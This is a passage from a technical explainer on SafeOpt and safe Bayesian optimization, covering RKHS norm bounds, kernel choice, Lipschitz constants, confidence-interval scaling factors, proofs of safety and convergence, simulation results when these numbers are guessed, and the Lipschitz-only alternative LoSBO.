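If the correlation is 0.5, the weights are −0.67 and 1.33, and the norm is 1.15. If it is 0.99, the weights are −49.75 and 50.25, and the norm is 7.09. Under the second kernel, the function should have almost the same value at both inputs, so a difference of 1 requires two large bumps that nearly cancel.

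Both figures are minima. The true function passes through the same two points, but it may take any values elsewhere. In the case with correlation 0.5, a third input halfway between a and b could have a correlation of 0.71 with each. The smallest possible norm would stay at 1.15 if f were 0.47 there, but would rise to 4.53 if f were 3. The first two trials give the same data either way, so a user could choose B = 1.5 after them without contradicting the data and still have a bound about three times too small.

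The same holds for any number of trials. As Wenzel and colleagues explain, the norm of the smoothest function through the data never exceeds the norm of f. It can only rise as points are added, and a finite data set doesn't determine how far. With noisy readings, even this lower bound is unreliable. Suppose f is zero everywhere, so its norm is 0, but two readings at inputs with correlation 0.99 come out as 0 and 0.1. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.71.

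### Membership is free on a grid, the norm is not

A user with continuous settings can supply the finite list of inputs by rounding each setting to a grid, but the list grows steeply with the number of settings. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 inputs and four give 100 million.

The finite list also seems to make the RKHS assumption unnecessary. Sui and colleagues note in a footnote that every function on a finite set belongs to the RKHS if the kernel is universal. A universal kernel, such as the squared exponential, is one whose functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. With n different inputs, the n-by-n matrix K of kernel values is invertible, so for any list f of n function values, the weights α = K⁻¹f reproduce the list exactly. The squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f, which is finite.

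This doesn't help with safety, because every function on the grid now belongs to the space, including one that is safe at one grid point and catastrophic at the next. Only the norm distinguishes such a function from a gentle slope. If a function jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring grid points with correlation 0.5, its norm is at least 1.15. On finer grids, this lower bound rises to 7.09 at correlation 0.99 and 70.7 at 0.9999. If the underlying continuous function lies outside the space, its norm on the grid grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

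The norm can be large for well-behaved functions too. Sui and colleagues ran a simulation with functions drawn from the Gaussian process itself on a grid of 2,500 points. Whatever the lengthscale, the squared norm of such a draw is the sum of 2,500 squared independent standard normal variables, so it averages 2,500 and the norm is about 50. Yet nearly all the function's values lie between −3 and 3 if the kernel's variance is 1. On a grid of 10,000 points, the norm would be about 100. Either number would be hard to guess from a plot of one of these smooth functions.

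B is also easy to misread because its meaning varies between texts. In the theorem of Sui and colleagues, B limits the squared norm, whereas Fiedler and colleagues and Berkenkamp use it to limit the norm itself. For the simulated functions, B would be about 2,500 under the first convention and about 50 under the second.

### Choosing the kernel

Before considering B, the user has to choose a family of kernels, a lengthscale and a prior variance. The family determines how smooth the functions are. Berkenkamp used a Matérn kernel whose space contains only functions with a well-defined slope everywhere. Some natural safety measures lack this property, such as the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle during a run. As a setting changes, the moment of closest approach can jump from one part of the path to another, which puts a kink in the graph. Such a function would lie outside the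 space on a continuous range of settings, but on a grid it lies inside, with a norm that depends on how fine the grid is.

The lengthscale can have the same effect. Take a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale λ, and let the true function be a single bump of width w, f(x) = exp(−x²/2w²). The norm then works out as

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \frac{w^2}{\lambda \sqrt{2w^2 - \lambda^2}} \quad \text{for } \lambda < \sqrt{2}\,w,$$

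and it is infinite for any longer lengthscale. For a bump of width 0.1, the norm is 1 with the matching lengthscale of 0.1 and 1.89 with 0.14. From about 0.1414 onwards the function is outside the space, and no value of B is large enough. An error of 42% in the lengthscale is easy to make. The opposite error does less damage: with a lengthscale of 0.05 the function stays in the space and its norm is 1.23, although the search then needs more trials.

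A wrong lengthscale does less harm with Matérn kernels. Changing the lengthscale alters the norms but not which functions the space contains, so a wrong value invalidates the bound B but not the assumption that the function lies in the space. Wenzel and colleagues set the squared exponential kernel aside partly because its space is rather small. A universal kernel can have a small space because functions in the space can approximate functions outside it. For example, sums of bumps can come arbitrarily close to a kinked function while their norms grow without limit.

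In ordinary Bayesian optimization, the program chooses the hyperparameters that make the data most probable and updates them as results arrive. Berkenkamp did not do this, because the algorithm collects its own data and the refitted intervals may fail to contain the true function. In addition, safe data come from around the seed, where the function may be flat, and a lengthscale fitted to a flat region will be too long for a steep drop beyond it.

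Berkenkamp therefore fixed the kernel before the flights and chose its settings by engineering judgement. For the second controller, the prior standard deviation (the typical size of the function's values under the model) came from a guess that tuning might improve on the starting performance by about 20%. The lengthscale of 0.05 was deliberately cautious and proved conservative on the real vehicle. Many other teams also fix their hyperparameters in advance. Stenger and colleagues add that it is not always clear how to determine them for a truly unknown function, and cite an experiment in which wrong hyperparameters led to safety violations.

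### From the norm to a limit on slope

B and the Lipschitz constant L look like two independent demands, but the first partly contains the second. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives the short proof. In an RKHS, the value f(x) is the inner product of f with the bump k(·, x). The difference between two values is therefore the inner product of f with the difference of two bumps, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

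$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|_k\, d_k(x, x'), \qquad d_k(x,x') = \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

The kernel defines a distance d_k, which is small when the values at two inputs are strongly correlated. For inputs with correlation 0.99, d_k is 0.14, so a function with norm at most 2 can change by at most 0.28 between them. A change of 1 requires a norm of at least 7.07, just under the exact minimum of 7.09 in the worked example.

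For a squared exponential kernel with variance 1, d_k is at most the ordinary distance divided by the lengthscale λ. The slope of f is therefore at most B/λ, so the user need not supply a Lipschitz constant separately. With B = 2 and λ = 0.1, for example, the constant is at most 20. This doesn't work for some kernels, such as the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/λ), which has a bounded slope but whose space includes functions that are infinitely steep at a point.

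A bound on the slope does not imply a bound on the norm, so a user who knows that the slope never exceeds L cannot conclude that B = Lλ. For example, the slope of |x| never exceeds 1, but its norm is infinite under the two smoother Matérn kernels. A function with a limited slope can still have kinks or fine ripples, and these can dominate the norm.

As with B, trials can refute a value for L but never confirm it. If two noiseless readings half a unit apart differ by 1, L is at least 2, but the function may be steeper somewhere untried. Methods for estimating L from data exist, but Fiedler and colleagues consider them unsuitable here because the trials they need would already have to be safe. L does have the advantage of a meaning outside the mathematics. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that an engineer may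 therefore be able to derive it from the physics or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues caution that this is not trivial either. L has to cover the steepest place in the whole range, which may well be near the edge of instability, where models are least reliable.

### Why engineering knowledge does not yield B

Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well and can write it in several ways. Fiedler and colleagues examined these formulas and concluded that none currently lets a practitioner calculate B.

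For an arbitrary kernel, the norm is the limit of calculations like the one with two inputs, using more and more points. These calculations need exact function values, and finitely many points give a lower bound on the norm. For continuous kernels on a bounded region, one can instead write f as a series of fixed component functions with coefficients c_i. The squared norm is then the sum of c_i²/λ_i, where the λ_i are positive numbers set by the kernel that shrink towards zero. For kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs, a similar formula uses frequencies in place of components, so the norm weights high frequencies most heavily.

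The last two formulas explain well what kind of function has a large norm, but to get a number from them the user would have to know how strong every fine component is, because a tiny coefficient divided by a much tinier λ_i can dominate the sum. In figures from Wenzel and colleagues, the parabola x² has norm 3.6 under the smoothest of their three kernels, while a ripple shaped like sin(2πx) but only a tenth as high has norm 6.5. An engineer who knows that performance roughly follows a parabola could easily overlook such a ripple, whose norm alone would exceed a bound that was generous for the parabola. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has used these formulas to turn realistic prior knowledge into a concrete upper bound.

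They suggest why the gap attracted little attention. In most other uses of kernels, a proof requires only that the function belong to the space, and the program never uses the value of the norm. SafeOpt needs a bound B on the norm to run with its guarantee, because B is part of the scaling factor, which affects the width of every confidence interval.

That also rules out simply choosing an enormous B. In the bounds that Fiedler and colleagues use, the scaling factor is always larger than B. In the earlier example, a single measurement of 2 with noise variance 0.01 and a scaling factor of 2 certified a neighbour at correlation 0.8 as safe. With B = 3, the lower end of the neighbour's interval drops below −0.2, so it is no longer certified. With B = 20, even the measured input would fail the safety test based on that one measurement. A sufficiently cautious guess leaves the algorithm at its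 seed, and a user with no sense of the norm's scale cannot tell which guesses are cautious.

Wenzel and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to estimate the norm. They compute the smoothest function through the data on a series of ever denser grids, record how its norm levels off, and extrapolate. On test functions with known norms, the estimates were very close. Their second procedure, which aims at an upper bound, succeeded in almost every case, but for the sine wave under the roughest kernel it returned 4.49873, just below the true value of 4.49880. The method needs exact function values, a dense grid and the freedom to evaluate the function anywhere. They used up to 513 points for one input variable and 6,561 for two. Those conditions hold when a computer calculates the function, as when engineers replace a slow control program with a fast approximation, but not when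 the function has to be measured on a robot or a patient. One could apply the method to a simulator, but the result would carry over only if the real system were no rougher than the simulated one, and friction or delays missing from the simulator could add the fine detail to which the norm is most sensitive.

### What the assumption offers in return

The alternative is to assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. A guarantee of 99% would then be an average over functions. It could hold even if 99 robots out of 100 never had an unsafe trial and the hundredth had one every time the algorithm ran on it. Wenzel and colleagues consider the random model unsuitable for many control problems because a particular robot has one fixed function.

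The norm bound requires no probability distribution over functions, so the user need not argue that the robot is typical. Berkenkamp notes that an adversary could choose f, provided that its norm is at most B. Even if the adversary knows the kernel, the seed and the algorithm and picks the worst function the bound permits, the confidence intervals will still contain that function with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability refers only to the measurement noise. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe accept this part of the framework and call membership in the space a harmless assumption in most cases, but they consider the need for a known bound a severe limitation.

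The guarantee is strong because it holds even if an adversary chooses the function within the assumed limits, and B is hard to find for the same reason. Without a limit, the adversary could choose a function that agrees with every measurement so far and drops sharply at the next untried input. Measurements cannot rule out that function, so the user has to rule it out by fixing B in advance. The same is true of L, and any method that certifies untried inputs needs some limit of this kind.

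## What exactly is guaranteed, and why does the proof work?

If the user supplies a valid seed set, kernel, norm bound and Lipschitz constant, Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a run of SafeOpt will both keep every trial safe and, after a finite number of trials, give an answer close to the best value it could safely reach.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that f has Lipschitz constant L, that its squared RKHS norm is at most B, and that every seed is safe. The noise must average zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and no error may exceed σ. The scaling factor is √β_t, with

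$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here γ_t is the information gain, the most that t noisy trials can reveal about the function under the Gaussian process model. The algorithm's answer at trial t, written x̂_t, is the certified input with the highest lower bound. For a chosen accuracy ε, let t* be the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

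The term |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of inputs in the reachable set for a perfectly known function. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$f(x_t) \ge h \;\text{ for all } t \ge 1, \qquad f(\hat x_t) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } t \ge t^*,$$

where f*_ε is the best value in the set the algorithm can reach when it learns f to accuracy ε.

The theorem keeps the probability of at least one unsafe trial at or below δ for the entire run, however long it lasts. By comparison, if each trial had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a run of 100 trials would include at least one unsafe trial with probability 63%. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so if a workshop tunes 100 robots with δ = 0.05, the guarantee may fail in up to five of the runs on average.

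The real rate of unsafe trials should be lower than δ, because a run counts as a failure in the proof if any confidence interval misses the true value, and many such misses are harmless. For example, an interval that lies entirely below the true value only makes the algorithm too cautious.

### What the algorithm can reach

Suppose the algorithm has learned f to within ε at every input in a set S. The slope limit then lets it certify

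$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \left\{ x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S \right\}.$$

This is the one-step reachability operator. Applying it to its own result adds the inputs that are two steps away. Repeating this until no new inputs appear gives R̄_ε(S_0), the reachable set at accuracy ε.

A safe input can lie outside this set. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 10 as inputs, with L = 1, a threshold of 0 and 2 as the only seed:

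| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Knowing the value at 2 exactly certifies every input up to 2.4 away as safe, which adds 0, 1, 3 and 4. The expansion ends there because the value at 4 is only 0.6, too low to certify an input a full step away, and none of the other inputs certifies anything beyond 4. The inputs from 6 to 10 are all safe, and 10 has the highest value of all, 4.0, but the theorem compares the answer with 2.4, the best value on the left side of the gap.

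A larger ε can shrink the reachable set further. With ε = 0.6, input 2 certifies only inputs 1 and 3, and input 3 then counts as 0.9, which is slightly too low to certify input 4.

If the slope limit is correct, the algorithm can never cross such a gap. Suppose it used an input x′ on the near side to certify an input on the far side. Every point on the straight line between them is closer to x′ than the far input is, so the same calculation would show that those points are safe too. But the line crosses the gap, where the function is unsafe.

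One way around this limit is for the user to supply another seed on the far side, if one is known. Another is to use the variant of SafeOpt that also accepts the Gaussian process's own lower bound. This variant can certify an input beyond the gap if the kernel correlates it strongly enough with inputs already tried. Sui and colleagues say they can prove a version of the theorem for this variant, but with the number of inputs in D in place of |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1, which usually means a longer worst case. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) propose GoSafeOpt, an algorithm that can search for the global optimum while guaranteeing safe exploration with high probability.

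### Why every trial is safe

Berkenkamp writes out the short safety proof as an induction over the safe sets S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on. It uses one fact from statistics, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval C_t(x) contains f(x) for every input x and every trial t. The rest of the proof assumes that all the intervals do contain f(x).

The seeds in S_0 are safe by assumption. Now let x′ be any input in S_t. By the definition of the safe set, some input x in S_{t−1} satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. Therefore

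$$f(x') \;\ge\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h.$$

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz condition, the next holds because the interval at x is valid, and the last is the test x′ passed. So x′ is safe, and since the algorithm only tries inputs in S_t, every trial is safe.

The chain never uses the safety of x itself. The safety of the seeds matters only because it makes their initial lower bounds true.

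A wrong interval can lead SafeOpt to certify an unsafe input. In the run by hand, a lower bound of 2.3 at input 3 certified input 5, two steps away. If the true value at input 3 were only 1.9, the function could fall to −0.1 at input 5 without breaking the slope limit, which would make a trial there unsafe.

The argument doesn't depend on where the intervals come from, so researchers can replace them and keep the rest of the proof. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps SafeOpt's safe set, maximizers and expanders and derives new intervals for general noise models. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound with the same structure as a Gaussian process interval. This bound holds with certainty as long as the noise stays within its limits and the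 function belongs to the RKHS, so an algorithm that used it would have no failure probability δ.

### Why the search finishes

An algorithm that only ever tried the seed would be perfectly safe, so the other half of the theorem shows that SafeOpt also makes progress. The proof of this half uses a measure of how much information the trials have added to the model.

Srinivas and colleagues use the mutual information between the function and the measurements at a set A of inputs, which for a Gaussian process is

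$$I(y_A; f) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det\left(I + \sigma^{-2} K_A\right).$$

K_A is the matrix of kernel values among the inputs in A. With a kernel variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a single trial gives an information gain of ½ ln 101, or about 2.31. A second trial adds the same amount if its input is uncorrelated with the first, 1.52 if the correlation is 0.9, and only 0.34 if it repeats the first input. The information gain γ_t is the largest total that any choice of t inputs could give.

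This quantity limits how long the model can stay uncertain. The information from a sequence of trials equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t} \ln\left(1 + \sigma^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\right),$$

so a trial at an uncertain input adds a lot and a trial at a well-known input adds little. If the algorithm kept finding inputs with wide intervals, the sum would soon exceed γ. From this it follows that the squared widths of the intervals at n chosen inputs add up to at most C_1βγ, with β and γ taken at the latest trial.

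The rest of the proof divides the run into stages, which are periods in which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, the two candidate sets can only lose members and the intervals can only narrow. The algorithm always tries the widest candidate, so the widths at successive trials never increase and the latest is the smallest. After n trials in a stage, its square is therefore at most the average:

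$$w \le \sqrt{\frac{C_1\,\beta\,\gamma}{n}}.$$

Once n reaches C_1βγ/ε², every candidate has an interval no wider than ε.

Suppose that at this point some input x′ is still uncertified, but the algorithm could certify it from an input x in the safe set if it knew f(x) to within ε. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander, and its interval is therefore no wider than ε. The lower bound at x is then at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′, so the safe set grows and a new stage begins. If there is no such x′, the safe set already contains everything reachable at accuracy ε.

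Each new stage adds at least one input to the safe set. The safe set always stays within R̄_0(S_0), because valid lower bounds never exceed the true values. This limits the number of stages and gives the factor |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 in the theorem.

The last step is to show that the returned input's true value is within ε of the highest in the final safe set. Let x° be the input with that highest value. It is a potential maximizer, so its interval is no wider than ε and its lower bound is at least f(x°) − ε. The algorithm returns the input with the highest lower bound, so that input's true value is also at least f(x°) − ε.

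### How wide the intervals must be

Both halves of the theorem rest on the scaling factor, whose formula has improved a great deal since 2009.

The formula in the SafeOpt theorem comes from Srinivas and colleagues. Take a norm bound of 1, γ = 5, δ = 0.05, trial 10 and unit noise. Then ln(10/0.05) is about 5.30 and its cube about 148.7, so

$$\sqrt{\beta_{10}} = \sqrt{2 + 300 \cdot 5 \cdot 148.7} \approx 472.$$

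The interval extends 472 standard deviations to each side of the mean. If the seed has a true value of 0.8, the threshold is 0 and the trials have unit noise, it would take about 350,000 repeated trials at the seed to raise its lower bound above the threshold, even if the factor stayed at 472.

Much of this width is unnecessary. Srinivas and colleagues state that they did not optimise the constants in their bounds. The last step of their proof only requires β to exceed both 144γ ln(t²/δ) and a smaller term, which in this example would allow a factor of about 74. The cubed logarithm covers both terms in a single expression but gives a much larger number.

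Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, found a far tighter bound:

$$|f(x) - \mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \left( B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)} \right) \sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

In this formula B limits the norm itself, and R is the sub-Gaussian noise level, so the errors no longer need a fixed maximum size. For the same numbers the factor is

$$1 + \sqrt{2\,(5 + 1 + 3.0)} \approx 5.2,$$

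and the seed in the example would need about 44 trials instead of 350,000.

The two terms correspond to two sources of error. Even without noise, the posterior mean differs from f because the model has data at only some inputs and pulls its predictions towards zero. This error is at most Bσ_{t−1}(x). The other term bounds the error that measurement noise adds to the mean.

The noise term is harder to control because the algorithm chooses each input after seeing earlier results, so the errors affect which data it collects. Chowdhury and Gopalan construct a quantity that grows when the accumulated errors are large but whose average never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. To extend this to all trials at once, they consider the first trial at which the bound could fail.

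Both formulas need γ, which is hard to compute exactly. Srinivas and colleagues note that finding the most informative set of inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the input with the largest posterior variance, obtains at least 63% of the maximum, so dividing its result by 0.63 gives an upper limit on γ. The user can compute this limit before the first trial, because the posterior variance does not depend on the results.

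An upper limit may be well above the true figure. With unit noise and a kernel variance of 1, ten trials can yield at most 3.5, so the example's value of 5 is higher than necessary. With 3.5, the two factors would be about 393 and 4.9.

The data-dependent formulas avoid γ altogether by using the information in the trials that actually took place. Fiedler and colleagues published one in 2021, based on the theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. In 2024 they pointed out that a slightly better one follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2012, which machine learning researchers had rarely used. It can be written as

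$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where β_t is now the factor itself and not its square, and λ is the noise variance that the user enters in the Gaussian process model. The two data-dependent formulas are identical when λ is 1 or less.

| Formula | Noise | What it needs besides B, δ and the noise level | Factor in the example |
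|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, 2009 | Bounded | Trial number and an upper limit on γ | 472 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017 | Sub-Gaussian | An upper limit on γ | 5.2 |
| Data-dependent | Sub-Gaussian | Kernel values among the inputs tried | 3.9 to 4.6 |

The range in the last row covers every possible choice of ten inputs when λ = 1 and the kernel variance is 1. The factor is 3.9 if all ten trials are at the same input and 4.6 if they are at ten unrelated inputs. SafeOpt's early trials cluster around the seed, so its factor would start towards the lower end.

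Constants also differ between texts that cite the same result. Berkenkamp's thesis has 4 in front of the square root where Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula works out to √2, which gives a factor of 13.0 in the example.

### How many trials the theorem requires

Take a reachable set of 100 inputs, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and unit noise, and freeze β and γ at the values from the example, about 223,000 and 5. The constant C_1 is 11.5. A single stage may then take

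$$\frac{11.5 \times 223{,}000 \times 5}{0.1^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ billion}$$

trials. The theorem allows for 101 stages, so t* is about 1.3 × 10¹¹. At five seconds a flight, the quadrotor would need more than 20,000 years. Freezing β was generous, too, because it grows with the trial number. If it grows as the formula prescribes while γ stays at 5, t* rises to about 3.5 × 10¹³.

The tighter factor helps a lot but not enough. With 5.2 in place of 472, the same calculation gives about 16 million trials.

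The number is so large partly because the example's noise is ten times the required accuracy. Measuring one value to within 0.05 either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,500 repeated trials, or 150,000 for 100 unrelated inputs. The rest of the excess comes from the proof, which treats each stage as if the algorithm had learned nothing in earlier ones and allows for each stage certifying only one new input. In a real run, one good measurement often certifies many inputs and narrows the intervals at many others.

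Whether t* is finite depends on how fast γ grows. Srinivas and colleagues show that for the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^{d+1}, which is slow enough. For the Matérn kernel used on the quadrotor, with two settings, their upper bound is roughly t^{2/3}. Since β is nearly proportional to γ in the original formula, βγ could grow faster than t here, and the condition might never hold. The finite list of inputs prevents this, because γ eventually grows only logarithmically on such a list. With 10,000 pairs of settings, however, γ may take a very long time to slow to that rate.

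Sui and colleagues ran their experiments for 100 or 300 trials, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used 30 flights. These runs are too short for the convergence theorem to guarantee anything about the quality of the answer. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results, which are evidence of how the algorithm behaves on those particular functions.

The theorem is still useful. Its safety guarantee does not depend on t* and holds from the first trial. Its convergence guarantee rules out getting stuck the way SAFE-UCB does with a fixed factor. It also shows what makes a problem hard. With β and γ fixed, halving ε quadruples the number of trials, and doubling the reachable set roughly doubles it.

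The user also doesn't have to wait for t*, because all the candidates' intervals may shrink to the stopping width ε much earlier. A large scaling factor delays this too. With unit noise, shrinking the interval at a single input to a width of 0.1 would take about 11,000 trials at that input with a factor of 5.2, and about 89 million with a factor of 472.

### A fixed function or a random one

The theorem is frequentist, meaning that f is fixed but unknown and only the measurements are random. The Gaussian process is used only to compute a mean and a width. Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that their model of the function and the noise is unrelated to how the rewards arise.

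The Bayesian reading, in which f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, makes the scaling factor much easier to derive. Given the data, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ_{t−1}(x) and standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x), however the algorithm chose its inputs. The probability that it lies more than c standard deviations from the mean is at most e^{−c²/2}. Adding up this probability over all inputs in D, and giving trial t a share 6δ/(π²t²) of the permitted failure probability, leads to

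$$\beta_t = 2 \ln\left( \frac{|D|\, t^2 \pi^2}{6\delta} \right).$$

The shares add up to δ over all trials. As in the original theorem, the scaling factor is the square root of β_t. At trial 10, with 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, it is about 5.0. Its formula contains neither B nor γ, and the factor grows only slowly with the number of inputs.

The Bayesian reading also gives the probability that a single input is safe. In the first worked example, one measurement of 2 gave a nearby input a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.60. If the model is right, the function has a 0.4% chance of being below the threshold of 0 at that input. A frequentist cannot assign this probability, because they treat the function as fixed, so the input is either safe or not.

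Srinivas and colleagues explain that neither the frequentist theorem nor the Bayesian one implies the other. The frequentist theorem holds even for the worst function within the norm bound B, but it doesn't cover the Bayesian case. On a continuous range of inputs, a random draw from the usual Gaussian processes is rougher than the functions in the RKHS and has infinite norm with probability 1, so no value of B is large enough. The Bayesian theorem doesn't guarantee anything about any particular function in the RKHS.

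*Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) covers safe optimisation in the Bayesian setting, where both the payoff and the constraint are drawn from Gaussian processes. For the random functions in Sui and colleagues' simulation, the factor in the Bayesian bound would be about 6.4 at trial 100, with δ = 0.05. These functions typically have norms of about 50, so Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound would need a factor above 50 for the same data.

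## What happens when the required numbers are guessed, and what can replace them?

Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants set the scaling factor by a rule of thumb instead of taking it from a theorem. Besides the quadrotor's factor of 2, they list two robotics teams that used 3 and a paper by Sukhija and colleagues that used 4.

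A team that does use a formula has to guess the norm bound B instead. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) set B = 3 when they ran SafeOpt on film ratings and a simulated chemical reactor, because they could not calculate the true norm. Most teams also set the kernel and its lengthscale by hand.

### How often a guess fails

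Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on artificial functions, for which they knew every number. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and lengthscale, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean across the whole interval. On average, the function left that band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

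The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, which is larger than the average. Since the count can only lie between 0 and 10,000, the band must have held almost always for many functions and failed almost always for others. This is partly because the check covered the whole interval, while the measured inputs lay only between 0 and 1. Far from the data, the model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a function that rises above 2 there leaves the band regardless of the measurements. SafeOpt doesn't certify inputs that far from its data, so the count overstates the danger of running it.

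Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the original SafeOpt algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant, calculated from the true function. In the table, final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
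|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |

With a factor of 2, the worst function had unsafe trials in 2,862 of its 10,000 runs. With the norm understated as 2.5, the worst function had them in 1,338. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, but in this second case the worst function's failure rate was about 13 times the 1% that the user had allowed. The average failure rate was 0.86%, so a test that reported only averages would have missed the problem.

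Fiedler and colleagues use the name Real-β-SafeOpt for the version with the correct norm and the data-dependent formula from the previous section. It made no unsafe trials, but almost a third of its runs never got started. To see why, suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the algorithm spends 20 trials at its seed. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 14.1, which puts the lower bound 0.32 below the mean. With the guessed factor of 2, the gap would be 0.045. If the seed were only 0.2 above the threshold, the algorithm could therefore certify its neighbours with the guessed factor but not with the valid one.

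A correct norm bound does not guarantee safety if the lengthscale is wrong. With a lengthscale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt made unsafe trials again. The paper reports them in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the average across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, but both are far above 1%. A lengthscale five times too short slowed the search. Using the wrong family of kernels with the right lengthscale made almost no difference to performance.

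### Why guessed factors have often worked

Guessed factors seem to have worked much better on real hardware. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that several robotics teams, including the one that flew the quadrotor, have succeeded with them.

The simulations and the hardware results are compatible. If 3.95% of runs contain an unsafe trial, a team would need about 17 runs for an even chance of seeing one, so a team that tunes two or three robots will probably see none. A deliberately short lengthscale, like Berkenkamp's, can also make up for a small factor.

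Cautious search of this kind is reasonable for tuning a machine that can survive an occasional failure. Using it on a patient is much harder to defend, because nobody can tell beforehand whether the unknown function resembles the average or the worst function in the simulations.

### A slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues also proposed an algorithm whose safety does not depend on the norm at all. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO, needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that no measurement error exceeds. After each trial, it enlarges the safe set by the rule

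$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \left\{ x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1}, x) \ge h \right\}.$$

For example, if L = 1, the threshold is 0 and E = 0.2, a reading of 2.3 shows that every input within 2.1 of the measured one is safe.

The safety proof takes one line. The error is at most E, so the true value at the tried input is at least y_{t−1} − E. The function can fall by at most L times the distance on the way to x, and therefore

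$$f(x) \ge f(x_{t-1}) - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h.$$

If the seeds are safe, every later trial is safe too, with certainty and not merely with high probability.

LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process and looks for expanders and potential maximizers, but it uses the model only to choose among inputs that the rule has already certified as safe. A bad model therefore cannot cause an unsafe trial, though it can waste trials. This means the user can adjust the scaling factor during the run or refit the lengthscale to the data, and f does not have to belong to the RKHS.

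A safe input whose true value is only just above the threshold h can still give a reading below it, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine. If errors never exceed b, setting E = 2b prevents these false alarms. The rule then certifies only inputs whose true value is at least h + b, so even the worst error leaves the reading at or above h.

On the 100 test functions, LoSBO with a factor of 2 made no unsafe trials and reached a final performance of 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. But the conditions were favorable, since the errors in the main comparison were at most 0.01, each seed's true value was at least E above the threshold, and the slope limit L came from the true function. LoSBO also had a valid L in the tests with a wrong lengthscale or kernel, so those tests don't show how it behaves when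 L is wrong.

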